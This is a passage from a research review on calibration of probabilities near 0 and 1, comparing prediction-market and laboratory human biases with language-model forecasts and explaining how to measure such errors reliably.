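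Some of the error may come from how people phrase the questions. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". That tendency affects the intercept of the calibration line as well as any slope. A model that copied it would overstate the chance of whatever event the question named. For example, it would give too high a probability both when asked whether a bill will pass and when asked whether the bill will fail.

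Hope seems to have a similar effect. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, people can open markets about their own goals, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 of these markets. The goals succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with a gap of 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The gap for personal goals appeared within a day of trading, even when the person who set the goal never traded. It was absent when the market was about something the person would not want, such as falling ill. A model trained on such markets could learn to be too optimistic about people's plans while remaining nearly calibrated about elections.

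### Slopes by subject and time

An average over all contracts hides large differences between subjects. Le estimated calibration slopes from 58.7 million Kalshi trades, grouped by subject and by how long before closing the trade took place. Some of the results are:

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
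| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices on Kalshi are too close to 50% at almost every point. If the intercept is 0, a slope of 1.83 means a political contract priced at 70 cents wins about 83% of the time, and one priced at 5 cents wins about 0.5% of the time. Polymarket shows the same pattern, with political slopes averaging 1.45. In most subjects, prices are also closer to 50% when the closing date is further away.

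Le used only prices from 5 to 95 cents, so these slopes are not evidence about rarer events. Extending the political slope to a price of 1 cent would give a true probability of about 1 in 4,500, but the data cannot confirm this. The individual entries are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. In a finer grouping that also separates trades by size, Le estimates that about half of the variation among slopes is noise, though the political result remains after correcting for it.

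The measured bias also depends on how much weight each trade gets. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. This may help explain why Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects. They gave an obscure contract the same weight as one on a presidential race, whereas large trades dominate the slopes in the table. Also, two-thirds of their prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, where Le has little or no data.

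Short-term weather prices err in the opposite direction, by being too extreme. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined 2,189 markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the daily peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Cheap contracts were overpriced by only about 0.9 points two days ahead, and were slightly underpriced in the last several hours. The error is mostly overconfidence in the favorite, so a single calibration slope would spread it evenly over both ends and overstate the mispricing of longshots.

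Sports prices become poorly calibrated just before the market closes. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, analyzed 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Prices were well calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the close. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope rose to 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey, where contracts priced from 10 to 40 cents almost never won. The trades cover only seven to eleven weeks of games, so there are far fewer independent outcomes than trades, and the exact slopes are uncertain.

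Moshrefi also found an error in how people combine events. A *parlay* pays only if several bets all win, so its fair price is the product of their probabilities when the games are unrelated. Parlays of two to four bets sold for about that price, but the typical parlay of eight bets cost 7% more and the typical parlay of eleven cost 31% more, even though the individual bets were priced accurately. A model trained on parlay prices could therefore overestimate the chance that many events all happen, even if it estimates the chance of each one correctly.

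### Probability weights in the laboratory

Psychologists have measured probability weighting by asking people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described the weights with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. A 1% chance then gets a weight of 5.5%.

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different formula from assumptions about how people choose:

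w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

Snowberg and Wolfers fitted Prelec's formula to racetrack odds with an α of 0.928, which gives a 1% chance a weight of 1.6%. At 0.65, a typical value for laboratory choices, the weight is 6.7%. Under the formula, people give too much weight to probabilities below about 37% and too little to those above. Polymarket's price errors change direction near 50 cents instead, as one would expect in a market where the prices of "yes" and "no" have to add up to about a dollar.

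The laboratory weights are the right size to explain a model that assigns a 5% probability to events that happen 1% of the time, but they measure how much a probability affects people's choices, not how likely people think the event is. Suppose an experimenter tells someone that a ticket has a 1% chance of paying $200, and the person refuses to sell it for less than $11. If they value money in proportion to the amount, they are giving the 1% chance a weight of 5.5%. They still know the chance is 1%, because the experimenter told them, so a model that estimated it at 5.5% would be making a mistake that they did not make.

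Anyone comparing a model with these curves also has to check which quantity is the input and which is the output. Moshrefi fitted a version of Prelec's formula to prices from the last ten minutes of games, found an α above 1, and concluded that the distortion was the opposite of the laboratory one. But that curve converts a price into a frequency of winning, whereas a weighting function converts a probability into a weight. Reversing the curve replaces α with 1/α, which is below 1, so the late prices were too moderate, as laboratory weights are.

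### Certainty and averages

When people say how sure they are of their own answers, the probabilities they give are usually too extreme. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people who were certain of an answer to a general-knowledge question were wrong roughly one time in five. If someone says 99% and is right 80% of the time, the implied calibration slope in log odds is 1.39/4.60, or 0.30, far below any in Le's table.

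If forecasts had a slope that low, events given a 1% chance would happen 20% of the time. Few forecasters are likely to do that badly on rare events, because "no" is a safe answer to most questions about them, while quiz questions have no equally safe answer. The quiz results are therefore better evidence of how people express certainty than of how large their errors on rare events are. A model could still learn to write "99%" where a careful person would write "80%".

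Averaging people's forecasts can produce a probability that is too close to 50%. If nine forecasters give an event a 1% chance and one gives it 41%, the average is 5%. When the nine are right, that is five times the correct probability. Jonathan Baron and colleagues showed in 2014 that averaged forecasts can become more accurate when they are moved closer to 0% or 100%. A model trained on the average forecast could therefore become too moderate.

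In the table below, the figures for Kalshi politics and weather come from Le's slopes and assume an intercept of 0.

| Human source | Direction of error | Size near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all subjects | Too moderate from 4 cents up; no steady direction below | At most 0.5 points below 10 cents; 0.1 to 1.1 points at 95 cents and above |
| Kalshi, all subjects | Too moderate | 5-cent contracts win about 3.4% of the time |
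| Kalshi, politics | Too moderate | 5-cent contracts win about 0.5% to 2% of the time; no data below 5 cents |
| Kalshi, weather in the last day | Too extreme | 5-cent contracts win about 6% to 12% of the time; no data below 5 cents |
| Polymarket, temperature six hours before the peak | Favorites overpriced | About 10 points at 75 to 95 cents; under 1 point for longshots |
| Kalshi, sports in the last ten minutes | Too moderate | Hockey contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never win |
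| Manifold, personal goals | "Yes" overpriced | 4.4 points on average over all prices |
| Laboratory choices | Small chances get too much weight | 1% gets a weight of 5.5% or 6.7% |
| Certainty about quiz answers | Too extreme | "Certain" answers are wrong roughly one time in five |
| Averages of forecasts | Often too moderate | Depends on how much the forecasters disagree |

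## Measuring a model's stated probabilities near 0 and 1

Most human errors near 0 and 1 are a few percentage points or less, so a model that copied them may be off by equally little. A standard calibration test would probably miss errors this small because such tests include few very unlikely events, models answer in round numbers, and the usual scores barely change when a 1% event gets a 5% forecast. The tester has to deal with these problems before collecting any answers.

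### Choosing the questions

The tester can calculate the correct probability for some questions, such as card draws and medical-test problems that state how common a disease is and how often the test errs. The tester can then measure the error in each individual answer without waiting for outcomes.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 24 scenarios of the medical-test type, combining base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% with two levels of test accuracy. The correct answers ranged from 8.3% to 87.3%, so even the scenarios with a 1% base rate did not have answers near 0 or 1. If a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, the correct answer is 1% only when the base rate is about 0.11%.

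Questions like these show whether a model distorts a probability it can calculate, but not how well it judges rare events in the world. For example, a model may correctly calculate that two dice have a 1 in 36 chance of showing double six and still give every unlikely coup a 5% chance.

Real events test that judgment directly, but each one provides only a yes or a no, so the tester needs hundreds of them. The events should also have happened after the model's training data ended, which can be hard to ensure. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as the end of its data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that GPT-4o, when told in the prompt that it was November 2023, correctly named November 15 as the day of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The paper acknowledges that the model could have guessed the day from earlier news. A model's release date is a safer boundary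 than its stated cutoff, provided that the model can't search the web.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and counted those that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as "post-cutoff". But the paper's own table lists later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models tested, in one case January 2026, so those models may have read about some of the outcomes during training.

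Questions with distant deadlines can distort the measurement, mainly for rare events. *Pitfalls* gives the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", from a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024. Such a question can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". A dataset that includes such questions therefore contains the unlikely events that happened but omits those still pending, which makes a model's low probabilities look too low. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for the same reason. Testers can avoid this error by using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test, whatever the outcome.

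Developers create a similar problem when they write questions from news reports after the events, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model could infer the answer from the detail in the question.

Mistakes in recording outcomes matter far more in the tails than in the middle. *Pitfalls* cites an automated system that recorded the wrong outcome for 1% to 5% of questions. If events have a true chance of 1% and 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, the dataset will show them happening

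0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.030

or 3.0% of the time. A model that correctly said 1% would seem to underestimate them threefold. Almost all of this error comes from false "yes" records, and there are few "yes" records among unlikely events, so the tester can check every one by hand.

### Asking for the probability

Researchers should ask the model for one number and tell it that decimals are allowed. Jhang asked for "a number from 0 to 100 (decimals allowed)", and the published sample answers include 0.5%.

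The answer format should stay the same throughout, because it affects how many answers are near 0 or 1. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang asked models for either one probability or five weighted estimates about everyday situations. Across 15 model configurations, the five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at or below 5% or at or above 95% by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. These questions have no known correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show which format was more accurate. On the medical-test problems, where the correct answers are known, asking for weights as well as several estimates increased the average error by 2.75 points.

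The tester should also ask about the complement, in a separate conversation. Suppose a model gives 4% to "the bill will pass" and 98% to "the bill will fail", which implies a 2% chance of passing. In log-odds, the two probabilities of passing are −3.18 and −3.89. Their average, −3.54, corresponds to 2.8%, and half the difference between them, 0.36, measures the model's bias towards the outcome named in the question. A model could have copied this bias from Kalshi's traders, and without the second question it would look like overestimation of rare events.

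A stronger check is to ask a model about every outcome in a set where exactly one must happen. *Pitfalls* describes a conclave with 100 cardinals, exactly one of whom will become pope. If a model gives each cardinal a 5% chance when asked about them separately, its probabilities add up to 500% instead of 100%. The tester knows before the vote that they are five times too high on average. A model that passes this check may still be inaccurate, because its probabilities can add up to 100% and favor the wrong cardinals.

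Finally, the tester should ask each question several times in fresh conversations to find out how much the answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing this variation by lowering the *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), because this changes the model's behavior and may only move the variation somewhere else. For example, a model that sometimes answers 1% and sometimes 5% will give only one of those answers to each question at temperature zero, so the variation becomes a fixed error that repeating the question can't reveal.

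### Why multiples of 5 hide the tails

When models state probabilities, they often leave most of the scale unused. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their own answers with a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the ratings were multiples of 5, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Raising the temperature made little difference. At a temperature of 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of 5.

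This rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, where 50% and 55% are only 0.20 apart in log-odds. But 5% and 10% are 0.75 apart, and 0% and 5% are infinitely far apart. If a model judges every chance perfectly and then rounds to the nearest 5, its "5%" covers everything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and its "0%" covers everything below that. A 2% event gets 0%, which looks like extreme overconfidence. If the model avoids writing 0%, the event gets 5%, which looks like the favorite-longshot bias. In either case, asking more questions would not reveal that the model's judgment was sound.

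A tester can detect coarse rounding in a pilot run, before waiting for any outcomes, by counting how many different probabilities the model gives from 0% to 5%. If it gives only 0% and 5%, the test can measure the model's rounding but not its judgment of rare events.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than on the 0–100 scale. The 0–20 scale is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but each step is worth five percentage points, which forces the model to round. Jhang also found that smaller response scales increased the error on problems with known answers. A finer scale is better for rare events, for instance asking how many times in 10,000 the event would happen. This wording may change the answers in other ways, so the tester should compare both versions on questions where the probability is known.

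Some developers let users see how likely the model was to write each possible number. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses these probabilities to take a weighted average of the numbers the model might have written. If a model had a 70% chance of writing "5" and a 30% chance of writing "1", the result is 3.8%. This reveals some of the uncertainty that rounding hides, but the average still depends on which numbers the model is likely to write.

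Human forecasters also round, some more than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that typical forecasters favor multiples of 10%, while "superforecasters", the best performers in forecasting tournaments, most often forecast in increments of one percentage point. Researchers should round both sets of forecasts to the same increment before comparing the pattern of a model's errors with people's, because a difference in rounding could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in judgment.

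### How many questions the tails need

Suppose a model states a probability s for each of n unrelated events, and they actually happen with frequency f. If s were right, the observed frequency would have a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For the gap between s and f to equal two standard errors, the test needs

n = 4s(1 − s)/(s − f)²

| Stated | Actual | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 119 |
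| 2% | 1% | 784 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,584 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 7,984 |

The number of questions needed grows quickly because the evidence consists of the few events that happen. With 784 questions, about 16 events would happen if a stated 2% were correct, and about 8 if the true probability were 1%. These sample sizes are minimums because, by chance, the observed gap will fall below two standard errors about half the time. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1% needs about 1,300 questions.

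A test of a model's 2% forecasts needs questions to which the model gives about 2%, and a benchmark of several thousand questions may contain very few of these. The tester can count a 98% forecast as a 2% forecast of the opposite outcome, but only after checking that the model doesn't lean towards "yes". The tester can also add up different small probabilities and compare the sum with the number of events that happened.

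The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. If one party does unexpectedly well in an election, dozens of its unlikely candidates may win together. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Taking the grouping into account made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The required number of questions grows with the square of that ratio, so with the same degree of grouping, about 7,300 questions would be needed instead of 784.

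The conclave is a more extreme case, with 100 questions but only one outcome, because exactly one cardinal wins whatever the model predicts. *Pitfalls* notes that a forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% will look perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favorites, including the winner, and 0.5% to the rest. That forecaster will look worse calibrated, because one in five of the candidates given 10% won.

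Asking a model each of 784 questions ten times produces 7,840 answers but still only 784 outcomes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by *bootstrapping* whole groups. It draws questions or events at random many times, keeping all their answers together, and measures how much the result varies. Treating the 7,840 answers as separate evidence would make the reported intervals much too narrow.

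### Fitting the line and checking its ends

After collecting the answers and outcomes, the tester can fit the log-odds line from the first section and report its intercept and slope, with confidence intervals from a bootstrap over events.

Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers must decide how to handle them before fitting a slope. Jhang replaces anything below 0.5% with 0.5% and anything above 99.5% with 99.5%. The choice of limit can change the slope, because a 0% answer gets log-odds of −5.3 under this rule and −9.2 if the limit is 0.01%. A careful report would give the slope under at least two limits and the number of answers each limit changed. It would also list separately any events that the model gave 0% but that happened.

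Even a precisely estimated slope is weak evidence about calibration in the far tails. If the intercept is known and the model is close to calibrated, a question with forecast probability p contributes to the slope estimate with weight p(1 − p) times the square of the log-odds of p. This weight is 0.43 at a probability of 10%, 0.21 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. Forecasts around 10% and 90% therefore largely determine the fitted line, which is mostly extrapolation at 0.1%.

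The tester should therefore also count events directly in a few narrow bands chosen in advance, such as below 0.5%, 0.5% to 1.5% and 1.5% to 4%, and their counterparts near 100%. Each count needs an interval, but the usual formula, which is based on the normal distribution, fails here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that its intervals shrink to zero width as the observed frequency approaches 0 or 1. If a model gives 2% to 100 events and none happens, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and the model seems certainly wrong. The *Wilson interval*, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 3.7%, so 2% could still be correct. With eight events among 784 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 2.0%, which only just reaches the stated 2%.

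Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. This is a poor assumption for events that everyone expects to be rare, and it has some effect on the result when the sample is small. For example, if the event occurs in none of 100 questions, the method's best estimate of its frequency is about 1%.

Published studies more often report the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten, finds the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of events in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If a model forecast only events with a 1% chance and gave each a probability of 5%, its ECE would be 0.04. Yang and colleagues report values of 0.041 to 0.043 for the three best-calibrated of the five models they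 highlight, and describe such errors as small. A forecaster that is off by four points near 50% can thus have the same ECE as one that overstates every risk fivefold.

Errors inside a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives 1% to events that happen 4% of the time and 9% to an equal number of events that happen 6% of the time. In the bin from 0% to 10%, the average forecast and the actual frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. Chance can also raise the ECE, because every gap between forecast and frequency counts as positive, whatever its direction. With 1,000 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get an ECE of about 0.03. Dai and Wang note that rounding adds to the problem by leaving most bins nearly empty.

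The Brier score gives little reward for accuracy on rare events. *Pitfalls* describes a set of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only that each rare event has a 5% chance, but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.10. The 0.0016 penalty for saying 5% instead of 1% is also small compared with the uncertainty in published scores. In Li and colleagues' study, the 95% intervals on the Brier scores extend about 0.01 on each side.

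The logarithmic score is more sensitive, but wrongly recorded outcomes can distort it. *Pitfalls* shows that with such errors in the data, a forecaster can improve this score by avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%. A developer who tuned a model on such data would teach it to overstate the probability of rare events.

### How random noise imitates a bias

Noise can make a model with sound judgment look biased, and the direction of the apparent bias depends on how the researcher groups the data. Psychologists had already met this problem in studies of human judgment. Some studies grouped answers by the true probability and found people too cautious, while others grouped them by the stated probability and found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data.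 They then reproduced both results with a model of people who judge correctly but report their judgments with random error.

Random variation in a language model's written answers can make it seem to overestimate rare events even when its underlying judgment is correct. Suppose a model correctly judges an event to be 2% likely, or −3.89 in log-odds, and its answers vary around that value with a standard deviation of one log-odds unit. About two-thirds of the answers will fall between 0.7% and 5.3%. An upward shift in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal downward shift, so the answers will average 3.1%, about 50% too high.

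If the tester now sorts the answers by the probability the model stated, the result depends on which other questions are in the test. Suppose the questions' true log-odds are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of the true chances lie between 12% and 88%. Far more of these events have a chance somewhat above 2% than below it, so an answer of 2% is more likely to be too low than too high. Events that get 2% will happen about 5.9% of the time, and the calibration slope will be about 0.7, so by this measure the same model is badly overconfident.

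| How the tester groups the answers | What appears at 2% | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|
| By true chance | Events with a 2% chance get 3.1% on average | Overestimates rare events |
| By stated probability | Events given 2% happen 5.9% of the time | Underestimates rare events |

Grouping a model's answers by the true chance of each event shows how the model describes events of a given rarity, but this requires questions whose true chance is known. Someone who reads "2%" and wants to know what to expect needs the answers grouped by stated probability instead. Neither grouping can show on its own whether the underlying judgment is biased.

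A comparison between a model and humans has to group the data the way the human study did. Betting research groups bets by price, so a claim that a model has inherited the favorite-longshot bias should rest on outcomes grouped by the model's stated probability. Experiments on probability weighting start from a known chance, so a comparison with them should too. A researcher who compared a model's average answer for events with a 2% chance to Kalshi's calibration slopes could find a resemblance caused entirely by noise.

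Sorting by stated probability is also the stronger test for the favorite-longshot bias, because the bias pushes the slope above 1, while independent noise of this kind pushes it below 1. Such noise therefore can't explain a slope clearly above 1. An average stated probability of 3% for events with a 2% chance is much weaker evidence, because noise alone can produce it.

Repeating a question lets the tester measure the noise and remove some of it, but the tester has to average the log-odds, not the percentages. With ten repeats, averaging the log-odds reduces the noise from 1 unit to about 0.32. In the example, the average for 2% events falls from 3.1% to 2.1%, and the slope rises from 0.7 to about 0.96. Averaging the percentages would instead put every 2% event near 3.1%. Events given 3.1% would then happen 2% of the time, and noise alone would have produced an apparent favorite-longshot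 bias. If some answers are 0%, the median is safer than the average of the log-odds.

Averaging repeated answers removes only the variation between them. If a model misreads a question the same way every time, the error stays in the average and still lowers the slope. Rewording the question may expose some of these errors.

Random noise does not fully excuse errors in a model's stated probabilities. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who called overconfidence an artifact of random error seemed to mean something different by "overconfidence" than the psychologists who had set out to explain it. For someone who buys insurance on a model's advice, a stated probability of 2% when the true figure is 5.9% is a costly error, whether it comes from noise or bias. The distinction between noise and bias matters when a researcher wants to claim that the model learned the error from people.

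### A bias found in one bin out of ten

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe how easily a small sample can suggest a familiar bias. They tested a prediction market rather than a language model, sorting 178 resolved Polymarket contracts into ten bins by price. The most striking bin held 33 contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents. Their prices implied that 25% would pay out, but only 12% did.

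The 13-point gap is weak evidence that the market overpriced longshots. With 33 contracts, the standard error is 7.5 points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors, and it was the largest among ten bins. If the market were perfectly calibrated and the bins were independent, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one gap that large, in standard errors, in either direction. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* applies to every comparison a researcher runs, would require the largest of ten gaps to be about 2.8 standard errors.

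Zhang and Zhao also pooled the six bins at or below 55 cents. The prices implied that 60 of the 160 contracts would pay out, and 50 did. The gap is again 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.087, but this result was not picked as the most extreme of ten. Five of the ten bins deviated in the opposite direction from the bias, including the lowest one, which matters most for rare events. Zhang and Zhao conclude that the data are consistent with the favorite-longshot bias but too few to establish it. No bin held more than 50 contracts, so the sample was too small to distinguish 1% from 2%.

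### Judging a published calibration claim

The study by Yang and colleagues scores forecasts on 72,136 markets, but these belong to only 1,367 events, an average of 53 markets per event. The ECE weights every market equally, so events with many possible outcomes dominate it, and in many of those events nearly every market must end in "no". The study gives intervals for its Brier scores but none for the ECE, so the differences between 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043 can't establish a ranking. The models also saw current market prices, so the results don't show how well they would judge the same events without those prices. However, the forecasts concerned events that had not yet happened, which rules out most leakage.

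A reader can put the following questions to any such claim:

- Did the events happen after the model's release, or only after its stated training cutoff? Could the model search the web or see human forecasts?
- Could every question have resolved either way by the time of the test, and did someone check the "yes" outcomes among the unlikely events?
- Did the prompt allow decimals, and how many different values did the model use below 5% and above 95%?
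- How many separate events are there, as opposed to questions, markets or repeated answers? How many of the events that the model called unlikely actually happened?
- Does the study report the intercept and slope, and does it show the tails in narrow bands with intervals that remain valid when the count is zero?
- Did the authors group the answers by true chance or by stated probability, and does their conclusion match that grouping?
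- Did they measure how much the answers vary between repeats, and did they average them as log-odds or as percentages?
- Did they choose the bands and the main test before seeing the results? If not, how many comparisons did they make?
- Are the individual forecasts and outcomes public? Zhang and Zhao could not reproduce their own project's advertised 70% success rate against the market, because the records of the individual predictions no longer existed.

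## What studies have found about models at the extremes

Some researchers report that language models hedge too much when forecasting events, while others report that models are overconfident, mainly about their own answers. Both can be right because the reports mostly concern different kinds of probability. Very little of the evidence for either finding concerns events with a 1% or 99% chance.

### The case that event forecasts are too moderate

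*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news independently, and each gives a probability. Another copy looks into their disagreements, and a formula then moves the resulting probability away from 50%. The researchers added the formula because they concluded that language models hedge. They say a model will often give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, and 95% to an event that is certain.

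The paper gives two examples of this reasoning. In one, o3 was asked how likely it was that an index of US corporate bonds would gain value in the month after July 21, 2024. It noted that the index had risen in about 61% of past months, considered some news about interest rates, and answered 60%. The index did rise, but that doesn't show o3 was hedging, since a forecast close to the base rate may be exactly right when the evidence is mixed.

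The other example is closer to the error this report is about. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. Because the record had lasted 14 years, the model estimated that it had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in any given week, or about 0.6% over the month. The model then considered the Paris Olympics and possible changes to the Wikipedia page, and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". That left a 3% chance of the record being broken, about five times the historical rate. Swimmers break records more often at the Olympics, so some of that increase was reasonable, but a single case can't show how much.

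The statistical evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each forecast by √3 (about 1.73), a value taken from earlier theoretical work. This turns 60% into 67%, 97% into 99.8%, and 5% into 0.6%. The adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A gain from such a large multiplier suggests that the calibration slope is above 1, as it is under the favorite-longshot bias.

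### Other reasons the multiplier could help

The score of 0.1140 is for an average of ten runs. As the previous section showed, averaging percentages can make forecasts too moderate. For the noisy but unbiased model described there, averaging ten answers this way raises the calibration slope from about 0.7 to about 1.1.

But averaging probably explains only a small part of the result. A single run scored 0.1182, and the gap between that and 0.1140 depends on how much the runs disagree. The gap implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs on the same question. That is less than in the example, where even a slope of 1.1 would be far below 1.73.

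Alur and colleagues also applied multipliers to the median forecasts of superforecasters on the same questions, and the best-scoring multiplier was 1.72, almost exactly √3. They suspect that models hedge because they were trained to please raters, but the superforecasters had no such training. Either the human medians were also too moderate, or the questions happened to reward bold forecasts. The second explanation is plausible when many questions resolve in the same few weeks, because one rise in the stock market can settle dozens of them. The system's best multiplier was higher, at 2.27, so its forecasts may have been more moderate than the human ones. But the paper gives no interval for either number, and raising the system's multiplier from 1.73 to 2.27 improved its score only modestly.

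The improvement also came mostly from the middle of the scale. Forecasts between 60% and 80% gained most, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The Brier score makes this almost inevitable. If every forecast in the benchmark had been 5% for an event with a 1% chance, changing them all to 0.6% would have improved the expected score by 0.0016, a quarter of the system's gain. If 5% had instead been correct, the same change would have worsened the expected score by only 0.0019, even though the events would happen eight times as often as the new forecasts implied. The result therefore can't show whether o3's forecasts of rare events were too high.

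### The same multiplier a year later

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested the √3 multiplier again with a newer model and found instead that it made forecasts less accurate. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The multiplier worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

They applied the √3 multiplier to single runs. One passage in the paper describes the input as an ensemble mean, but the formula and the baseline score are those of individual forecasts. These forecasts were noisier than o3's, and averaging ten of them improved the score to 0.1417, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. Noise makes single forecasts too extreme, so a multiplier that makes them more extreme is likely to reduce their accuracy. A fair comparison with the first study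 would apply √3 to the ten-run average, but the paper doesn't report that result.

The prompt is unlikely to explain the reversal. It included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made GPT-5.1's forecasts more moderate and left more for the multiplier to correct.

The worse score doesn't prove that GPT-5.1's forecasts were too extreme. A multiplier of 1.73 could overshoot if the right one were 1.2, and the study tested no smaller multiplier. It also didn't test whether the 0.0025 difference could be due to chance, and it reports no separate scores for forecasts near 0 or 1. Still, the result makes it hard to treat strong hedging as a fixed property of language models.

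Other benchmarks also leave the direction of the error unclear. Li and colleagues gave six models only the text of Polymarket questions, with no search. On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always stating the overall frequency of "yes". The models also tended to make large errors on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.62 on those resolved from mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to hedge toward the base rate.

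Such hedging need not be an error, because a forecaster who knows little about an event should stay close to the base rate. On the later questions, the miscalibration part of Claude Opus's Brier score was 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between forecasts and frequencies but doesn't show the gap's direction. Li and colleagues cite KalshiBench, a 2025 benchmark by Lukas Nel, on which leading models were overconfident about 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than forecasting the base rate. The Bridgewater team found the reverse with o3.

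### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Researchers can also look for distortion without waiting for outcomes. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested whether models' probabilities obeyed rules that hold whatever the facts are. For example, the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without wind must equal the chance of rain. The models often broke such rules, in ways that resembled people's errors. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for events in the middle of the probability scale and least for those near 0 and 1, as people's answers do.

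Zhu and Griffiths explained this with the *Bayesian sampler*, a theory of human judgment. It assumes that a person brings to mind N cases, counts the k in which the event happens, and allows for the smallness of the sample by stating

(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β measures the caution. If N is 10 and β is 0.5, the average answer for an event with a 1% chance is (0.1 + 0.5)/11, or 5.5%. Most samples of ten contain no case of the event at all, and the person then says 4.5%.

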